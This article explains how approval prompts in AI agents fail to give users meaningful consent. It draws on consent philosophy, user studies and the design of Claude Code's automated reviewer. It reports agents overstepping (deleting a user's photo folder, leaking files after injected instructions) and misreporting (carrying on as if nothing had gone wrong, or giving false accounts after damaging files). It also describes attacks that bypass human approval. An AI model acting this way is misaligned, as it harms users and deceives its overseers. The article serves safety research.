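# Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent in agentic AI systems

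## What the failure is and what informed consent requires

Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent is a failure of AI agents in which a user approves an action without enough information to know what the action is. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, named the failure in April 2025.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, editing files or buying things, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Developers often add human-in-the-loop controls, which make the agent wait at certain points for a person's decision before it acts. An approval prompt is the message in which the agent asks its user to allow or deny an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this pause the most common and simplest safeguard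 for agents. The pause makes the approval prompt the main place where human judgment enters the work.

Commercial products rely heavily on user approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five of them in May and June 2026: the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Four of the five left decisions to the user at least some of the time, with frequent prompts. ChatGPT in chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. The exception was agent mode, where they could not set permissions for the remote browser at all.

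Clicking "Allow" approves an action, but it is meaningful consent only if the person knows enough about the action for the click to count as authorising it. Philosophers of medicine have argued for decades over how much is enough, and over whether the person must actually know it or only have had the chance to learn it.

### The entry in Microsoft's taxonomy

Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, define the failure as an agent asking for consent through a human-in-the-loop control but giving the user too little information to "meaningfully consent to the action."

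In their example, an agent can send emails only with the user's approval. It decides to send a sensitive document to several addresses. The approval prompt says that the agent will send an email, but doesn't show the recipients or the contents. The user approves, and the document reaches people who should not have access to it.

Every control in this story worked. The agent stopped, asked and waited, and the user answered the question on the screen. A log would show an approved action. The problem was that "send an email" describes a very wide range of actions, most of them harmless, and the user approved a harmful one.

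Bryan and colleagues give two reasons why agents make the problem worse. Agents hide much of their reasoning and decision-making from the user, who sees a request without the steps that led to it. They can also do more kinds of things than earlier systems, so uninformed consent can do more damage. The entry adds that users who have lost their knowledge of the work may be unable to consent meaningfully "even when provided with the required information," a complication that its own definition does not cover.

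That remark points to another entry in the taxonomy, organizational knowledge loss. In its scenario, an organisation hands its financial record-keeping to an agent, the agent's provider goes out of business, and nobody left on the staff knows how to produce the accounts. If the same staff had been asked to approve an accounting entry a month before the collapse, they could not have judged it, even if the prompt had shown every figure.

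The taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing ones. When it released the document, Microsoft described security failures as losses of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agentic system. Safety failures concern the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. Novel failures are unique to agents, while existing ones have already appeared in other AI systems but matter more in agents because they are likelier or more harmful there. Microsoft lists insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent as an existing safety failure. "Existing" seems right, since software asked people to agree to things they did not understand long before agents existed. "Safety" is less obvious, because the email example ends with a confidential document in the wrong hands, which looks much like a loss of confidentiality. The difference seems to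 be that the example has no attacker. Approvals that a user gives out of fatigue come under a separate security entry, on attackers who bypass human-in-the-loop controls.

All of this wording dates from April 2025. Microsoft released version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June 2026. Its announcement, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, lists seven additions, none of which concerns the intelligibility of consent, and mentions no change to this entry.

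The email scenario is hypothetical. Microsoft describes the first version of its taxonomy as largely forward-looking, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the taxonomy for anticipating failures rather than observing them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched public repositories of AI incidents and found 695 in which the interaction between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it broke down. In 38 of these, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One user asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

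This is close to Microsoft's failure but not quite an instance of it, because Wang and colleagues class it as a lack of visibility during the work, not as a defective approval. But there is a similar gap between what the user agreed to and what the agent did, since the clean-up turned out to include something the user would presumably have refused. The figure of 38 doesn't show how often such things happen, because the repositories hold only reported cases.

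The evidence for the remark about lost knowledge is weaker. Wang and colleagues have a category for users who come to depend on an agent's judgment, and they suggest that this dependence may reduce people's own competence over time. Their example at high autonomy is a Tesla driver who, after months of routine Autopilot use, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes of a fatal trip. This shows a lapse of vigilance, but not whether he had also become a worse driver, which is what matters for Microsoft's claim.

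### Three ways to approve without knowing

Microsoft's definition covers only cases where facts are missing. The remark about lost knowledge concerns a user who has the facts but cannot use them, and the security entry on fatigue concerns a user who has stopped looking. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other two, so it is useful to name each one.

In a disclosure failure, the approval prompt leaves out facts the user needs. The email example is a pure case.

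In a comprehension failure, the facts are on the screen but the user cannot work out what they imply. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The action breaks the user's rule only because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

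If the prompt shows only that last request, this is still a disclosure failure. Suppose the developer fixes it by showing the user a complete log of the agent's actions. The log includes the copying of the raw rows, but the user has to spot that earlier entry, connect it to the attachment and remember the restriction from the start of the task. A user who reads every line but misses the connection has had full disclosure and still does not know what they are approving.

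A similar failure is well known in medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many clinical trial participants don't understand that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not benefit them medically, even when researchers explain the trial in plain terms.

The remaining kind is the attention failure, in which the prompt shows facts the user could understand, but the user does not read or weigh them. A main cause, though probably not the only one, is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that comes with answering many approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners who use agents, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time, and fatigue. Skipping the details may be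 reasonable when a request looks safe and the agent has been reliable so far, but it can lead the user to approve an unsafe request that looks safe.

The three failures are harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. Comprehension and attention failures can both leave a record of a user approving a complete prompt, so someone who examines the record later may be unable to tell which occurred. Fixing one failure can also cause another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consent forms that disclose every serious risk and become so long that they hinder comprehension, and there is no reason to expect approval prompts to avoid this problem.

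### The conditions of informed consent

In the sense relevant here, a person consents to another's action under a particular description. A patient who agrees to an examination "to look for cancer" has agreed only to the touching that this involves. The user in Microsoft's example agreed to an action under the description "send an email", and much of the difficulty is that this description rules out so little.

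Bioethicists commonly list five conditions for valid consent: the person must have the capacity to decide, receive disclosure of the relevant information, understand it, decide voluntarily, and actually give consent. Microsoft's user meets three of these, being presumably a competent adult whom nobody forced and who did click the button. The disclosure condition is not met, and as a result neither is the understanding condition.

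Whether consent depends on disclosure or on understanding matters much more when information is disclosed but not understood, as in comprehension and attention failures, than when both conditions fail. Dougherty distinguishes the two conditions in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), and defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut. Under a disclosure condition, that release depends on what the person asking for consent has told the other person, while under an understanding condition it depends on what the person giving consent has understood.

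Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) did much to make autonomy the standard justification for informed consent, hold that valid consent depends on understanding. They treat consent as autonomous authorisation. To authorise an operation autonomously, a patient must understand its nature and purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. This understanding can come from any source. A surgeon who needs an operation may already have it, and can then give valid consent without being told anything. Doctors still have duties to disclose on this view, but breaching them does not by itself invalidate the consent.

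Patients regularly fail to understand what doctors tell them. If valid consent requires understanding, much of ordinary medical practice rests on invalid consent, and feasible reforms may be unable to fix this. One could accept that conclusion, but several philosophers have taken it as a reason to look for another account of valid consent.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer proposed the fair transaction account of consent in 2010. On this account, whether consent is valid depends on whether the party asking for it treated the other person fairly and responded reasonably to what that person said or signed. Their example is Ellen, who signs a form. Faden and Beauchamp would need to know what Ellen understood when she signed it. Miller and Wertheimer would look first at whether the other party gave her a decent opportunity to find out what she was agreeing to. The account is most persuasive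 when the patient is responsible for her own ignorance. If a doctor offers a simple explanation that the patient could follow if she tried, and she does not bother, it is hard to see what the doctor has done wrong by going ahead.

Defenders of the autonomy view reply that a researcher who can see that a volunteer has missed a serious risk, even after a good explanation, has reason to explain it again or recruit somebody else. It is hard to see why unless the volunteer's understanding itself matters. Other defenders concede more and hold that a real opportunity to decide autonomously already is autonomy over the matter, which brings the two accounts close together.

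Dougherty thinks both conditions hold, for different reasons. The argument for disclosure is that anyone seeking consent owes the other person reasonable help in deciding, which includes telling them the relevant facts. If a surgeon fails to mention that removing the prostate will cause sterility, and the patient agrees only because of that omission, the surgeon cannot appeal to the agreement afterwards. The duty covers only what the person asking could reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of dangers that nobody had yet discovered, but one who knew of them in 2000 would have that duty.

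Because this is a duty to take reasonable steps, it does not guarantee understanding. Dougherty accepts that, for some facts, consent can stand even if a person chooses not to learn what the other side has properly disclosed. People make this choice when they tick a box saying they have read the terms and conditions without reading them. They are responsible for their ignorance if the terms were of reasonable length.

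Dougherty argues that disclosure is not enough for valid consent, using the case of a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10 per cent chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. A third option, propping up the building with a beam, would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language. The medic uses gestures to propose moving the refugee, but cannot convey the risk or the alternatives, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has disclosed as much as possible, yet the thumbs-up does not seem to be valid consent to a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. The medic may still be right to act, but would have to justify it by the refugee's interests. Valid consent must therefore require a person to understand some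 facts, however well the other side behaved. Dougherty limits these to the central ones, such as the existence of major risks and benefits and the alternative courses of action.

Uninformed refusal carries more weight than uninformed consent. A thumbs-down from the same uninformed refugee would still matter, and might make it harder for the medic to justify going ahead.

### The email under the two accounts

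Dougherty means these claims to hold outside medicine, but applying them to agents requires one adjustment. A doctor asks for consent, discloses the risks and often performs the procedure too. An agent asks for consent and acts, but a company designs the consent prompt and decides what it includes. The duty to disclose presumably falls on that company, or on the organisation that deploys the agent.

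In Microsoft's original email example, the approval prompt shows neither the recipients nor the contents. On the autonomous authorisation account, the user's approval is not informed consent, because they do not understand the nature of the action, let alone its risks. The bare prompt would do no harm if the user had dictated the addresses and picked the attachment a minute earlier, but in Microsoft's example the agent made those choices.

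The approval also fails on the fair transaction account, but for a different reason. The user never had a fair opportunity to learn the facts. The system had them, since no agent can send an email without an address, and could have put them in the prompt with almost no effort. The user's ability to refuse or look for the details does not excuse the omission, at least on Dougherty's principle that people take responsibility for their own ignorance only after the other side has made a proper disclosure.

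Microsoft's phrase "sufficient information" leaves open how much a prompt must contain. American and British courts have used several standards for what doctors must disclose: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent. An agent that asks to send an email would probably not meet either patient-based standard without naming the recipients and the attachment. The professional standard is harder to apply because agent developers probably have no settled custom of disclosure.

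In a second version of the example, the prompt lists every address, names the document and states that it is confidential, but the user clicks "Allow" without reading any of it. For Faden and Beauchamp, the user still has not autonomously authorised anything, because they understand no more than they did in the first version. For Miller and Wertheimer, the approval can still be valid, because the user had the facts in plain words and the time to read them.

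Consent from a user who did not read the prompt can still stand, depending on how fair an opportunity they had to read it. One clear prompt in an afternoon is a fair opportunity. If the same prompt is the fortieth in an hour, after thirty-nine that did not matter, the case for consent is much weaker. A company that makes it impossible for anyone to keep reading has little basis for complaint when a user stops. The fair transaction account therefore does not always justify blaming the user, even where disclosure is complete.

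Dougherty's position on the unread prompt is less clear. The user chose not to read it, which counts in favour of letting the approval stand. But the fact that a confidential document will go to several people seems central to the action, closer to the risk of paralysis than to a minor side effect, and a person must understand such central facts for consent to be valid. It also matters what the party asking for consent knows. A doctor who has taken all reasonable steps and is innocently unaware that a patient has not understood the explanation has met the duty to disclose, but a doctor who can see that the patient has not understood will often have to try again. Software may often be in a position like the second doctor's. If a user approves a long prompt half a second after it appears, the timing available to the system is good evidence that the user did not read it.

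## The case for telling users more before they approve

The user of an agent usually knows what they want, and the software has the details of the next step, such as the address, file or command. Consent fails when the approval prompt doesn't let the user check those details against what they want, as in Microsoft's email example. If many failures are like that one, developers should fix the prompt before anyone takes the decision away from the user.

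The main reason to leave the decision with the user is that the agent may lack the information needed to judge whether an action is safe, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Suppose an agent proposes to delete every temporary file in a project folder. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, which the user may never have written down, and a more capable model would still lack that information. Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent was working. They think these requests work badly and should therefore be designed better.

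The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what happened. A prompt that names only the action doesn't help with any of these.

### Microsoft's recommendations

Bryan and colleagues (2025) advise developers to make sure that the data users need for informed consent exists and that users can see it. They also recommend that agents keep an audit trail, a log of their activity that people can inspect later. They admit that software has a poor record of obtaining meaningful consent, citing research on cookie banners. Their advice is general and does not specify what a good consent prompt contains.

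By June 2026, Microsoft's testers had spent a year attacking deployed agents, and had exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. Microsoft now advises developers to split a compound action into its parts before asking for approval. "Share the quarterly report", for instance, might cover exporting a file, opening its permissions and mailing a link. It also advises them to write the prompt from the underlying tool call, the operation the software will carry out, rather than from the agent's description, because a mistaken or manipulated agent can describe a harmful action in harmless words. Approval should also be more demanding for actions that are harder to reverse and could do more damage.

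Splitting actions into separate prompts helps when one prompt hides several of them. But Microsoft's testers also succeeded with chains of small steps in which no single step clearly needed review, even though the combined result did. Splitting doesn't help there, because the user needs to see the steps together.

### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to support a decision. Some reports belong to both groups.

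In one example, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a one-line shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The script changed one word, and a plain statement of that change would have been shorter than the script.

Other prompts are harder to fix. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code in the script. Microsoft's advice to describe the underlying tool call doesn't help much here, because the prompt already shows it. The user needs to know the effect, but often neither the user nor the agent can reliably predict it. Users also can't rely on agents to tell them afterwards what went wrong. Where the reports recorded an agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in another 11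 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that lets an agent's command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files. The user reviews a list of the actual changes, such as an added login key or a deleted log, and then keeps or discards them. The researchers tried it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. This won't work for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password, so the system has to ask before it allows access to sensitive files.

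The 290 reports are not a random sample, and uninformative prompts contributed to only about one in nine. A larger group, 80 users, had switched approval off, so they would never have seen a better prompt. Zhong and colleagues think a stream of uninformative prompts pushes people to allow everything. If they are right, better prompts would have kept some of the 80 from switching approval off, but the reports can't show how many.

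### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts in an experiment. In their invoice example, the file for the auditor held raw rows instead of totals. They call this breach a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

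Their remedy is an approval prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A recorder logs what each tool call actually did and ignores the agent's account of it. A tracker then works out where each file came from. If the agent writes a file $z'$ using the inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits the ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

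The rule is deliberately cautious. A file that really contained only totals would also be derived from the raw rows, so the prompt has to show how the agent made the file as well as what data it used.

The ledger shows the user's original restriction word for word, next to the exact tool, file and recipient. It then gives the consequence in one statement. In the invoice case, the statement is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The user can open the logged events behind the statement, and the ledger should show where evidence is missing. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

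Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence. Each person made 12 decisions, six on unsafe requests and six on legitimate ones, for 960 decisions in all.

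| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the full log and 29 with the ledger. Adding facts therefore accounted for 27 of the 37 avoided approvals, and reorganising them accounted for the other 10. This is good evidence that disclosure failures are common in conventional prompts and that developers can reduce them.

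The evidence that organising the facts helps is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, the reorganisation may have made no difference to what people approved. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

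People may have approved fewer unsafe requests partly because they were warier in general, since they also approved fewer legitimate ones. Wariness can't explain all of the fall, though, because the share of correct decisions rose from 68.3 per cent with the conventional prompt to 80.8 per cent with the ledger. The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

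### The cost of reading

At the median times in this experiment, 100 conventional prompts take about 27 minutes, 100 ledger prompts about 55, and 100 prompts with the full log about 64.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often requests are unsafe. Half were unsafe in the experiment, presumably far more than in ordinary use. Suppose only one request in 100 is unsafe and people approve safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the experiment. Replacing 100 conventional prompts with ledger prompts would then prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals, but would add 28 minutes of reading and nearly six refusals of legitimate actions. That is roughly an extra hour and a half of reading and 19 more needless refusals for each unsafe approval prevented.

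This would be well worth it if the unsafe action exposed a company's confidential files, but clearly not if it put a draft in the wrong folder. These figures may also be optimistic, because people get used to prompts that are almost always harmless. The calculation supports Microsoft's advice to require more approval for actions that are harder to reverse. If every file edit required a detailed prompt, most of the attention users gave those prompts would be wasted.

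### Better displays and missed errors

More information can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps. They mostly reviewed finished work, so the studies are only indirect evidence about approval, but reviewing and approving both require a person to find the important fact in a record of what an agent did.

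In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only approximate. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart, which emphasises process most, did worst.

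In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and compared this new display with the standard one. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new display and 72.9 per cent with the standard one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was higher with the new display, at 4.82 compared with 3.64.

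These accuracy results are similar to those for the ledger. Reorganising the record raised accuracy by about four points in one experiment and three in the other, but neither gain was large enough to rule out no effect. The results differ on confidence, which tracked accuracy better with the ledger than with the log.

One likely reason is that the summaries came from different sources. The Microsoft Research team wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. The ledger takes its facts from an independent recorder, and its user study assumed that every consequence statement was correct. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people and call for an experiment with deliberately faulty ones. Until someone runs it, the ledger's better results on confidence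 apply only when its statements are true.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people were overconfident even when they had almost everything they needed. Thirty-six people each worked on six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. Participants could see the code and the requirements, run their own tests and question the agent, and they knew the checks covered only basic functions.

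Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of them had simply clicked through.

Participants usually went wrong in choosing what to check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, nor would a sensible test of a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

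Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The difference gives some support to Microsoft's remark about lost knowledge, but it concerns people who had not yet acquired a skill, not people who had lost one by relying on agents.

### Evidence that users can check

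Defenders of better prompts can accept all of this as an argument against giving people more material, and still argue for giving them material they can use. Hossain and colleagues argue that a system should organise evidence as well as expose it, and let the user check every claim. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems make clear what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. In the billing task, a note that no test had included a refund would have pointed the user to the fault. In the aquarium task, the equivalent would be a prominent warning that the agent had estimated the youth price.

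Some evidence suggests that what users check matters more than how much they check. Participants in the programming study saw their results after the first three tasks, then fixed 51.4 per cent of hidden faults in the second round, up from 27.8 per cent in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. Practice may explain part of the gain, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not test a display that pointed out the gaps.

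Such a display would also have to identify the gaps, which is difficult when the user's instructions are vague or the recorder misses a step. And people check some parts more carefully than others. In the third Microsoft Research study, participants often verified the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on the theory of consent. A clear prompt with checkable evidence may be enough under the fair transaction account, but it would still be inadequate for some users under the autonomous authorisation account, since comprehension reached only 81.7 per cent with the ledger, the best prompt in the experiment.

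## The case for letting automated checks decide routine actions

People who use agents at work answer far more requests than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did, and nearly all of those requests are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code, the company's coding agent, prompts developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Advocates of automated checks argue that nobody can keep reading prompts at that rate, however clear they are, so software should decide the routine cases.

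### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Habituation was much weaker when the warning changed its appearance.

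Less brain activity doesn't prove that people behave less safely, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tracked people's behaviour for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and met privacy warnings. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially, but among people whose warnings kept changing appearance, it fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. Design can therefore slow habituation, at least when warnings appear about as often as people install apps.

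People also seem to carry habits from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of 12 versions. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because they had learned to accept such agreements. If so, people may approve even the first prompt they see from an agent out of a habit they learned from other software.

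*Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, examines a prompt that most people had stopped reading or had never read. In 2011, when the researchers collected their data, Android phones listed an app's permissions before every installation from the official store. Of 308 users surveyed, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the list the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90 per cent of apps triggered the prompt, so people learned little from seeing it.

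Attention alone would not have fixed this, since only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allow. But 22 of the 25 people in the laboratory study read other users' reviews before installing, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggested that a careful minority could protect everyone else this way. An automated reviewer is a model that takes over that minority's job by allowing an agent's actions, blocking them, or referring them to the user.

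### Warnings that people heeded

Web browsers provide the best evidence against giving up on prompts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what people did after 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The share of warnings that users clicked through ranged from 7.2 per cent for Firefox's malware warnings to 70.2 per cent for Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity. Users clicked through 33.0 per cent of Firefox's SSL warnings.

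Design probably explains part of that gap. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title. Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Up to 15 of the 37 percentage points could instead be due to Chrome not letting users bypass the warning on certain important sites.

Unlike an agent's prompts, the malware warnings were rare and nearly all correct. Many SSL warnings, by contrast, come from badly configured but harmless websites. Akhawe and Felt's counts imply that a copy of Chrome that showed any malware warnings showed about three over five weeks. Frequency seemed to matter among SSL warnings too. Chrome users clicked through the most common type 81.8 per cent of the time and the less common warning about expired certificates 57.4 per cent of the time, and they decided faster on the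 common one. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to fatigue and advise designers to limit the number of warnings. If an agent needs hundreds of decisions a day, its designers can follow that advice only if something other than the user makes most of them.

### Claude Code's auto mode

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes an automated reviewer that decides whether Claude Code's actions can proceed. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, because the user can inspect the edits later. The reviewer checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to make a bad decision. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000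 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two checks together blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

A blocked agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation. It should probably also block the email in Microsoft's example, because the agent chose the recipients.

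On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The evidence published in August concerns only Claude Code.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

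Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in the March report. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading.

Users may be approving requests without reading them, but a high approval rate alone can't show that. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests, and someone who never read anything would approve 100 per cent. A user who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 requests in 1,000, far more than safety requires, yet those 30 may not include the dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. It also notes that users reject an agent's proposed plans far more often, though a plan gives them more to disagree with.

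### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

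The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six. Both therefore stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
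| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These numbers are also a reason not to use both checks on every action. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone, because people refused only about 5 per cent of the commands that the reviewer missed.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate didn't change. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' drop, but those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

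Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, however, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had the habit of clicking "Allow". They may also have read the command without seeing the danger, which would be a comprehension failure. The experiment compared the reviewer with Claude Code's ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show how people would have done with a better prompt. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better with the ledger than with a conventional prompt, but they knew they had to judge each request and weren't 50 prompts into a coding session.

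### Whether testers behave like users

The testers had no code of their own to lose. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen in a test environment.

Research on browser warnings gives a rough idea of how much a study's setting matters. Akhawe and Felt compare the 33.0 per cent clickthrough rate they found for Firefox's SSL warning with two laboratory studies of slightly older versions, in which 55 to 80 per cent of participants clicked through. In one of those studies, 46 per cent of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If Anthropic's setting inflated approvals by the largest of these ratios, 80 to 33, ordinary users would approve about 36 per cent of dangerous commands instead of 86 per cent. They would then catch about 64 per cent, well above 13.6 per cent but still well below 89 per cent.

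Practitioners describe themselves more favourably. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default.

Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

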